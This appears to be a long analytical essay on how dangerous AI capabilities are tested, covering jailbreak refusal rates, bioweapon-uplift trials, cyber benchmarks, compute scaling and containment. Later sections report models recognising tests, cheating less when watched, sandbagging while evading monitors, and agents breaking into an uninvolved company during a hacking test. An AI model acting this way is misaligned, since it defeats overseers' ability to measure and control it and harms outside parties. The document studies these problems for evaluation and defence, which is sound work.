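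On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, and its released product also has classifiers, so these figures don't describe what happens to ordinary users. But they show why a rating should reflect the number of attempts a jailbreak needs as well as the harm in the answer.

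A rating would also have to account for a jailbreak's breadth. OpenAI has put particular effort into blocking "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests. A universal jailbreak could matter more than one that produces a slightly more harmful answer to a single question.

CISA now ranks software flaws partly by exposure and active exploitation. For jailbreaks, the equivalent criteria are whether a jailbreak works on the released product, with all the filters running, and whether people are already using it. SecureBio found nearly all the model's refusals missing, but the classifiers blocked every request, so its finding would look severe on a scale that rated the model alone and minor on one that rated the product.

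## Results that cannot be reproduced safely: help with biological weapons

SecureBio could send the same requests again to confirm that Astra's refusals had failed. But testers cannot use a sandbox to find out whether a model's answers would let someone make a biological weapon, because a safe copy of a pathogen would lack the property they want to test.

Evaluators therefore replace laboratory work with questions about it, a novice with an expert, or a dangerous virus with a harmless one. Each replacement makes the test differ from the real threat, so evaluators have to argue for what the result implies about that threat. The tests that differ least take the longest.

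### Questions about laboratory work

Multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry are the quickest test. Google regards the information in them as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model could help an attacker, while a low score is stronger evidence that it couldn't, as long as the model answered as well as it was able to.

Models now rarely score low on biology benchmarks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. The research group Epoch AI examined eight developers' evaluations in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* and found that public benchmarks were the most common biological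 test and that models soon reached the top of the scale.

Troubleshooting tests come a little closer to the real question. The Virology Capabilities Test tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in a complicated laboratory procedure. Experiments often fail, and a beginner without a teacher may then get stuck, so a model that can diagnose the failure could do part of the teacher's job. A high score confirms that the model can find the fault when someone describes the problem well. But experts write the questions in technical language, and Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know which follow-up questions to ask, or notice that an answer is wrong.

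Google also asks its models open-ended questions and has the answers examined for signs that they would help an attacker. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were mostly accurate but added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail that someone with modest resources would need.

### Experts against the internet

Expert red-teaming can compare a model's help with what is already available online, a comparison that a benchmark lacks. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google's experts divided each attack scenario into stages, summarised what a person could find online about each stage, and then tried to get something better from the model. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model largely saved time in collecting public information. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable but contained little new information.

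A written summary of the web is still a weak substitute for a person who has spent weeks searching it. Experts are also poor substitutes for novices, and using them can overstate or understate how much a model helps. Experts ask better questions than beginners, so they get more help from it, but they may dismiss as obvious an explanation that a beginner would have found valuable. Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro thought it might save time for people with technical training, but that it was of little use to people with less training and sometimes hindered them.

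Experts also disagree about an attacker's chance of success without a model's help. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), 15 experts tested a model that spends extra computing time on reasoning. They were asked how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success, and their estimates of this baseline varied. Even experts who agree on the factor by which the model raises the chance can therefore disagree widely about the added risk.

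In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues brought in an extra expert when two graders' scores were far apart, for instance by three points on an 11-point scale. On average, the graders gave the biological plans written with the model's help a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Both figures were below the study's thresholds, which were based on the record of real attempts. The averages can be used to compare the plans with one another, but nobody can find out whether 2.6% should have been 0.1% or 10%.

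### Novices at a computer

A trial with novices shows whether a model's knowledge helps the person using it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without biological training tasks done entirely on a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice tests over two months. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each. Novices with models did better than both novices with only the internet and experts.

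The headline figure was a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts the underlying rates at 5% without an AI model and 17% with one. Those rates differ by a factor of 3.4, so the published figure presumably comes from a statistical model. The gain is large by either measure, but the assisted novices were still wrong about five times in six.

Earlier trials gave less consistent results. Vaccaro and colleagues list an OpenAI trial with 100 participants that found a U of 1.15 on research tasks, and a RAND trial with 15 teams that found 0.94 on attack planning. Neither differed significantly from 1. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reported a significant U of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon. In a later trial, the same model scored 1.5, which was not significant. Because results vary this much, a single trial of this kind can't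 settle whether a model is above or below a threshold near 2.

### The Active Site trial

None of these participants had to keep cells alive or pipette anything. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this kind of lab work in the summer of 2025, in what Hong and colleagues call the largest and longest trial of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

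The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of experience in the main techniques. Of these, 77, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers so that blocked requests would not hide what the models could do. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI models before being assigned to a group, then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

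The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

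Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro cites preliminary results from a trial by "Panoplia Laboratories", which is Active Site's former name. This is the same trial as Active Site's. Both descriptions include novices in a physical laboratory, an internet-only control group, Gemini 2.5 among the models, and funding from the Frontier Model Forum.

Before the trial, Active Site chose as its main measure the share of people who completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates, U, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

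With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Active Site had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the success rate observed without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

These figures can go into the formula for a check that fails to confirm a flagged result. Suppose there was a 50% chance that a model doubled a novice's odds of success and a 50% chance that it had no effect. With s at 0.36 and f at 0.05, a non-significant result lowers the probability of a doubling only to about 40%. Starting from the same 50%, the probability of a tripling would fall to about 22%. The probability of a fivefold rise in the success rate, from 6.6% to 33%, would fall to roughly 1%, because the trial would almost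 certainly have detected it. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models but weak evidence against a doubling.

The other measurements point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the results were in, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled the tasks. It put U at about 1.4 for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect, and reports signs of a small one.

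Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that could bias its results in either direction. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks as separate exercises, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether they could have completed a whole project. But many had little experience with AI, and 40% of the group with access to models never uploaded a picture to one. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

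### Wrong advice about DNA

Some readers took the trial as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier, while others thought the 2025 models weren't good enough. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out, and published the results in November. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice.

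They looked closely at the DNA assembly task because its first step needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, yet only 12 completed the task, so most appeared to have failed in the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, and only some of those were correct. According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

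As a rough calculation, if all 60 had started with the right pieces and method and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. If the same proportion as before had gone on to complete the other central tasks, about eight people with models would have finished all three, compared with five without. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Even the resulting U of about 1.6 would have been too small for the trial to detect reliably.

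Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. The second improvement may matter more, because novices are likely to write such prompts. Better advice should raise the success rate, but measuring the increase would require another trial.

### A trial that outlives its models

The trial was out of date almost as soon as it finished. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during its last weeks, and Active Site added them too late for participants to use them much. Google had already assessed Gemini 3 Pro when the paper came out in February 2026, and had published its report on Gemini 4 Argon by the time of the reanalysis. By comparison, OpenAI's second check of Astra's cyber skills took 25 days.

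Such delays matter most when a trial finds no uplift, because the next model may still help novices. A finding that a model does help them remains useful, since its successors will probably help at least as much. In Anthropic's figures, as Vaccaro and colleagues list them, U on a task about reconstructing a virus rose from 1.32 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5, although Anthropic did not give the number of participants. Opus 4 was one of the models in the Active Site trial.

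Google acknowledged that the trial had tested an earlier Gemini model, but still treated the preliminary results as a useful signal about Gemini 3 Pro. The reanalysis makes that inference look weaker. Gemini 3 Pro had improved notably on a benchmark of DNA assembly problems, the same kind of problem on which the 2025 models had misled users.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 4 Argon

Google has decided both ways on whether its models pose a biological and chemical weapons risk, and it reversed one of those decisions. On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It based this mainly on the model's general ability and the judgment of the 15 experts, who thought the model helped substantially more than web searches with some parts of an attack. Outside testers had found that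 the model's planning had improved, but that it also made errors only an expert would notice.

Google DeepMind said it needed more detailed study to decide whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) itself. Since it could not rule this out, it released the model with extra safeguards. In November, Google reported that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It published the conclusion without the analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether the conclusion was based on new tests, a closer look at the old ones or a different standard.

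The standard had changed in the meantime. In August, a model reached the CCL if it could significantly assist someone with few resources, substantially increasing that person's ability to cause mass casualties. In September, Google revised its framework to base the definition on expected harm. The new definition covers a wider range of attackers but requires more than capability, because expected harm also depends on how likely an attack is.

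Google considers the new definition better calibrated to real-world harm, and may be right. Under it, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold that Deep Think had crossed, although it outscored Deep Think on the DNA assembly benchmark. A security team that rewrites a detection rule can run the old and new versions on the same traffic and compare the alerts. Google could have done something similar by publishing its verdict on Deep Think under both definitions.

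In October 2026, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the CCL, so the new wording had not permanently removed the doubt. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses whether the model recognised the weapons tests or deliberately underperformed on them, which Google's accounts of its weapons tests for the two 2025 models did not do. Deep Think's status was in doubt for about three months. A laboratory trial of Argon on the scale of Active Site's would take longer than that to plan, run and analyse.

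### Designing a better trial

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The Active Site trial didn't test the model alone because a chatbot can't do laboratory work. But a model can choose pieces of DNA by itself. If the researchers had tested the models alone on that step, they might have discovered the bad advice before the trial began instead of a year after it ended.

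Another proposal, from Vaccaro and colleagues, is to use an equivalence test to interpret trials that find no significant difference. Researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would be worrying, then check whether the data exclude that much. Their example is a U of 5, or a fivefold increase. The Active Site interval ends at 2.62, so it excludes a fivefold increase but not a twofold one. Whether the trial was reassuring depends on which of these increases a developer should worry about, which can't be decided statistically.

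Ruling out small effects would require a much larger trial. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had, to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Detecting a rise to 33% would take about 45 in each group. Researchers also need to know the starting rate to choose the trial's size, and forecasters had overestimated it, expecting 12% of the internet group to finish. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies for this reason. They also recommend recording each step a participant completes, which provides far more data than counting a handful of complete successes.

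A larger trial would still use a harmless task in place of the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing every task by 18 numbers, for features such as complexity, required expertise and how easily others would detect it. Researchers could then calculate how similar the two tasks are and use the result to estimate whether uplift on the harmless task predicts uplift on the dangerous one. In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the harmless task is a valid substitute.

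The example uses made-up parameters, and much would depend on the details. With the same parameters, a task with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. "Valid" here means only a correlation of at least 0.25, so uplift on one task may account for as little as about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other. To set the parameters properly, researchers would have to measure uplift on the target tasks. They can do that for moderately sensitive tasks and extrapolate to the most dangerous ones, but those will always lie outside the data.

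To deal with the delay, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmarks:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where each BM is a benchmark score and each β is a weight estimated from earlier trials. A developer could then obtain a forecast within days and save human trials for spot checks and for models with a worrying forecast. At present, there are too few comparable trials to estimate many weights. A forecast would also be least reliable for a model that scores higher than any in the earlier trials, which is usually the model that the developer wants to know about.

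### Do benchmarks track the risk?

The proposal assumes that benchmark scores and real uplift rise together, which is in dispute. In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They want better benchmarks, built around the tasks an attacker would have to complete. Anthropic was more tentative that year. Because its models' scores were improving, it could no longer confidently rule out uplift, so it added safeguards as a precaution. Hong and colleagues watched novices struggle for eight weeks and concluded that strong benchmark results may overestimate what models contribute in a laboratory.

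Much of the disagreement is about where novices fail. A model that answers more questions correctly will help more of them if they fail for lack of knowledge, but it won't help much if they lack manual skill. The trial and its reanalysis contain evidence for both views, but they weaken the manual-skill view more than the first result suggested. Over half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. In the DNA task, about half of the people who requested materials went wrong before manual skill mattered.

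This gives some support to benchmarks, at least for steps done on paper. A benchmark of DNA assembly problems measures something that held the participants back. It would probably predict uplift better if novices wrote the prompts, since the 2025 models did worse when the prompts were poor. The support does not extend to the later steps. Of the 12 people with models who completed the DNA task, at most four finished all three central tasks, and the reason can't be found in any benchmark.

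To judge the benchmark evidence for themselves, outsiders need to know how developers ran the tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They picked these three because their documentation was among the most detailed available. According to Gupta and colleagues, no model report examined in the work on STREAM met all of the standard's criteria.

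## Why a failed test can understate the risk

The worked examples treated s, the share of real cases that a check confirms, as a known number. In practice, s depends on how skilled the testers are, whether the file or model behaves normally during the test, and whether anyone considers the findings together. It also falls over time, because a check made in March can't account for tools that attackers get in June.

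### The Heartbleed challenge, 2014

In April 2014, the developers of OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt connections, disclosed a flaw that became known as Heartbleed. It let anyone on the internet copy up to 64 kilobytes at a time from a server's working memory. At worst, that memory might contain the site's private key, the secret that proves the site's identity. If so, almost every affected site would have to replace its key. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, feared that replacing all its customers' keys at once could overwhelm the companies that issue certificates.

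Cloudflare's engineers attacked one of their own servers and searched gigabytes of its replies without finding the key. They could plausibly explain this, because the server stored its key in memory that the flaw did not seem to reach. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) concluded that stealing a key was at least very hard and "may in fact be impossible". The company acknowledged that it had not proved this, so it put a vulnerable server online and invited the public to try to steal its key.

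About nine hours later, a software engineer named Fedor Indutny obtained the key. Sullivan reports in *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge* that Indutny had sent at least 2.5 million requests. Ilkka Mattila of Finland's national cyber security centre succeeded 50 minutes after him with about 100,000 requests. Rubin Xu, a doctoral student at Cambridge, needed only the first 50 blocks of memory he collected.

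Cloudflare's *The Heartbleed Aftermath* explains what the engineers had missed. A server can leave part of the key in memory when it handles an encrypted connection. Their test server had handled few connections, but the public one was busy. The engineers had also searched for copies of the key, while the winners knew how to recognise a fragment and work out the rest. The explanation about memory was correct for the original key but did not account for the fragments.

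Gigabytes of replies means at least 30,000 of them. By the rule of three, that many failures would put the success rate below about 1 in 10,000, but only for the engineers' search method on a quiet server. Xu's 50 blocks show that this limit was a poor guide to what a different attacker could do on a busy server.

The mistake did little damage, because Cloudflare had already begun replacing keys. The episode is good evidence for using outside testers, though AI developers can copy the method only in part. Cloudflare could safely invite the public to attack its server, which held nothing of value and received 75 million attacks in five days. Inviting the public to test a possibly dangerous model would mean releasing it, so AI developers have to rely on a few outside teams with limited time. Outside teams also don't always find more than the developer does. Irregular's results for Astra were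 less alarming than OpenAI's own.

### Better tools for the same models

In 2024, researchers at Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. A model had to read the source code and give an input that would trigger the error, without writing out any reasoning first. The models did badly, and the researchers concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

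Glazunov and Brand (2024), from Google's Project Zero team, which looks for unknown software flaws, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. Human researchers form a guess, try it and adjust. Glazunov and Brand's Project Naptime let models do the same. It gave them room to reason, tools for reading code and watching a program run, and an automatic check of whether an attempt had worked. GPT-4 Turbo's score on one set of tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00. On a harder set, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

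Naptime also allowed more attempts, but the extra attempts explain little of the rise on the first set. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 after one attempt with Naptime, compared with 0.20 after 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt. Part of the gain on the harder set came from an easy, unintended solution to some of the problems. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

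The same tools barely helped a weaker model. On the first set, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 with Naptime after 20 tries and 0.19 without it. A tester who had tried the tools only on that model might reasonably have given up on them and missed their effect on its successor. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 until Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a flaw, after which it scored up to 0.72.

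None of this made the 2024 models dangerous. Glazunov and Brand thought the models still needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. But Willison notes in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that later that year, Naptime's successor found an unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. The successor was built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.02 or less on the first set with Meta's prompt.

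Developers have had similar trouble with their own tests. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, points out that Google DeepMind raised a model's score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. On a set of research tasks, METR got 0.51 from an Anthropic model where Anthropic got 0.21, although Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman deliberately chose bad examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

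### What more computing time reveals

Even with good tools, a model may fail because the testers stop it too early. Testers usually limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes while working. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these limits on seven benchmarks. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they compared the usual limit with a larger one:

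| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

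Generous starting limits partly explain the small gains on the two software benchmarks, but not those on HealthBench, where the models hardly improved even with over 600 times the usual allowance. The gains on FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the researchers used only 12 of its problems.

AI models get much better at hacking when they are given more computing time. All ten models that AISI ran on a set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts such results into a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation,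 because the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours.

AISI thinks that extra computing time helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an attack and seeing whether it succeeds. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Larger budgets raised scores on hacking exercises but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, in which the model investigates an intrusion from records. Someone planning a biological attack gets slow and ambiguous feedback, so a low score on a written biology test is presumably less likely to be due to a small token limit. However, McFadyen and colleagues warn that a model may stop improving because of how testers set up the task. HealthBench scores rose by 14 points when models could submit several answers and the researchers counted the best, though a novice might not know which answer was best.

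A tester can run the model at several token limits and plot the scores. If the curve is still rising at the largest limit, the score is a lower bound. If it has flattened, a failure is better evidence that the model can't do the task, at least with those tools. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 for a 50-million-token run and a maximum below $60. At that average, running 71 exercises five times each would cost about $3,550, which is little for a leading developer. But success rises by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubles, so each further gain costs more than the last.

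A wider safety margin takes fewer resources, but these results make it hard to decide how wide it should be. The sevenfold increase in the time horizon came from computing time alone, and Naptime raised one score twentyfold. Newer models also gain more from extra computing time than older ones, so a margin based on last year's models would probably be too small. There are strong reasons to have some margin, but nobody has shown that any particular size is enough.

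Testers may also have to withhold tools that an attacker would have. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests to make them more realistic. It tightened that access after an incident this summer (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The change was sensible, but it can make a failure harder to interpret if the model needed something from the internet.

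### Models that recognise a test

An analyst who suspects that a file is waiting before it acts, as the malware in 3CX's app did, can run it for longer or study its code instead. Testers have fewer ways to find out how an AI model would behave outside the test, because nobody can yet predict its behaviour from its internal workings with much confidence.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes this may behave better in a test of conduct than it would in real use, or deliberately do worse than it can in a test of ability. Most published rates come from tests of conduct, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability evaluations.

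In 43% of Anthropic's automated behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested both that it took the situation for a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, readers know the results are less reliable but can't correct them.

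An experiment on a closely related model suggests how much a failed test could understate the risk. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task in which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and reports the comparison for only one artificial task. If the pattern holds more widely, a tester whose task looked like a test would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five.

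Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in the OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests overstated the problem rather than understating it. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its performance if the explanation was correct and lowered it if the explanation was wrong. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test for reasons that have little to do with safety. How often models recognize a test doesn't show, by itself, whether the test overstates or understates the risk.

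There is less evidence that models deliberately hide an ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could sometimes underperform when told to, but found no evidence that they tried to unprompted. That may be out of date, since *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites later results in which models did worse on tests that appeared to be about safety than on tests that appeared to be about capability. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could underperform without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade them, so the tests show that Astra can hide an ability but give little idea of how often it would do so unprompted.

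Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests removes the most common reason for a low score, but the model may still underperform deliberately. Monitoring its written reasoning is a weak check for this if Astra can evade the monitoring. Training the model on the task, as METR's template requires, should work better because it rewards the model for doing its best. A model that still fails after training probably lacks the ability, although one capable enough to recognise the training might resist it.

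Some developers try to make tests more realistic instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details and having a new model continue them. This makes the test harder for the new model to detect. The method suits common kinds of misbehaviour, but ordinary conversations rarely contain a serious attempt to build a weapon.

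Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), which summarises a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that models then did more covert harm. This is direct evidence that the awareness had been making them look safer. Hobbhahn also warned that attempts to train it away may only make it less visible. To check whether such training had worked, developers would need to know how the model behaves when it is certain nobody is testing it, which they can't observe before release.

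### Minor findings that combine

Suppose the online shop has two flaws. One lets an outsider log in as a junior member of staff. The other lets any member of staff take full control of the server. An outsider who uses both can take over the shop, but a team that rates the flaws separately may leave them for the next routine update, because the first gives access to almost nothing and the second requires a staff account.

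The same can happen when a model helps a little at each stage of a plan. Suppose a plan has five stages, and a person has an independent 50% chance of getting through each. Their chance of completing the plan is about 3%. If a model raises the chance at every stage to 60%, U is only 1.2 for each stage. But the chance of completing the plan rises to almost 8%, so U for the whole plan is about 2.5.

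Testers who studied the stages one at a time would probably miss small gains that multiply across the whole plan. A trial needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a stage's success rate from 50% to 60%. Five smaller trials could all show no significant effect, which a developer might find reassuring. To be sure that a model did not double the chance of completing the plan, the developer would have to rule out a relative gain of about 15% at every stage.

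Real stages are rarely independent. The people who get through one would often have got through the next anyway, which reduces the combined effect. The Active Site trial offers slight evidence for this. Its pooled estimate of U was about 1.4 for a typical task. Multiplying that across the three central tasks gives 2.7, just above the range the trial found for people who completed all three. But the pooled estimate was very uncertain, so the two results may not conflict.

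One impossible stage can also cancel the gains at all the others. In AISI's tests, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virus-recovery protocol as non-experts with only the internet. Models could also find the genetic sequences needed for a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA, but they struggled to design the whole plasmid, partly because they put sequences in the wrong order.

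Google DeepMind used this kind of reasoning to clear Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a passage that Stein-Perlman quotes, it found that the model did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The argument is sound as long as the bottleneck stage stays hard, but the risk can jump if that stage becomes easier. If a person has a 60% chance of completing each of four stages and a 1% chance of completing the fifth, the plan succeeds about once in 770 attempts. If the chance at the fifth stage rises to 50%, the plan succeeds about once in 15. A developer relying on a bottleneck needs to test that stage especially well and consider whether an attacker could get past it without the model, for instance by hiring someone.

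In cybersecurity, testers can run the whole chain of an attack. AISI's practice network The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI records how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes, so the results distinguish a model that completes 28 steps from one that completes none. No model finished until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Nobody can safely run the whole chain for a biological weapon, so developers have to combine results from separate stages using assumptions about how the stages interact. If developers stated these assumptions, outsiders could at least try different ones.

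### How long a verdict lasts

Cloudflare's conclusion about Heartbleed held for nine hours. Security teams expect their conclusions to become outdated as software and attack techniques change. The flawed code had been in use on the internet for two years before the public learned of the flaw, and any test during that time that did not look for it would have missed it.

A test result for an AI model can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Better tools can bring out more of the model's ability, as Naptime did. In late 2024, the best outside software for running models as agents raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over a basic set-up, according to AISI, though the gap has since narrowed. If testers stopped at a token limit because few attackers could afford more, their result also becomes less reassuring each time the cost per token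 drops.

The next model may also be much better than its predecessor. In a 2025 report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. AISI later used a stricter measure of success and estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded that trend. AISI also found that recent progress looks about 60% faster when models get 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

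A developer can use these rates to convert a safety margin into time. Suppose a model can handle tasks a quarter as long as those that would worry its developer. At a doubling time of eight months, successors would close the gap in 16 months. At 4.7 months, they would take a little over nine months, and if progress were 60% faster than that, they would take about six. A developer that planned its next full evaluation for a year later would run it in time under the first estimate but too late under the other two.

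Changes to safeguards can invalidate a verdict more suddenly. A verdict that relies on classifiers no longer holds if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the developer publishes them. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the classifiers and train it not to refuse, and the developer can't recall the copies.

Even if the original model stays secure, others may publish one with similar capabilities. AISI's report cites estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by four to eight months in 2025. The estimates concern general ability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. But a developer that relies on its own filters to restrict access to a capability may get only months of protection from them.

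There is good evidence that repeated testing can work. SecureBio found that Astra's refusals had vanished by running an old test on a new version. Retesting on a fixed schedule is less useful if the important change comes between tests, so developers also need to retest when better tools appear, prices fall sharply or more people get access. Tests can also become too easy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set, even with the 2.5-million-token limit, so AISI could no longer tell from those tasks how much further their abilities extended.

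## Precautions during the check, and dangers of the check itself

A developer with a worrying result can restrict what the model does while testers find out more, without treating the danger as certain. Security teams do the same with a suspect machine. These restrictions take time and money, but they can also protect outsiders from the testing itself. In July 2026, AI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into a company that had no part in the test.

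### Isolating the laptop

When a payroll clerk's spreadsheet starts a second program, the analyst can disconnect the clerk's laptop from the network before knowing whether the program is malicious. The clerk loses an afternoon's work if the program is harmless, but if it is malicious, the intruder cannot use the laptop to reach the payroll database while the analyst checks.

Incident responders call this containment. Nelson and colleagues define it in the current NIST guidance as preventing an incident from expanding, and they expect most incidents to need some form of it. Antivirus software can quarantine a file automatically, and other tools can move a laptop to an isolated network for repair. Staff can choose measures faster if they have agreed on criteria in advance, including how long each measure should last. For example, an emergency block might stay for a few hours and a temporary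 workaround for two weeks.

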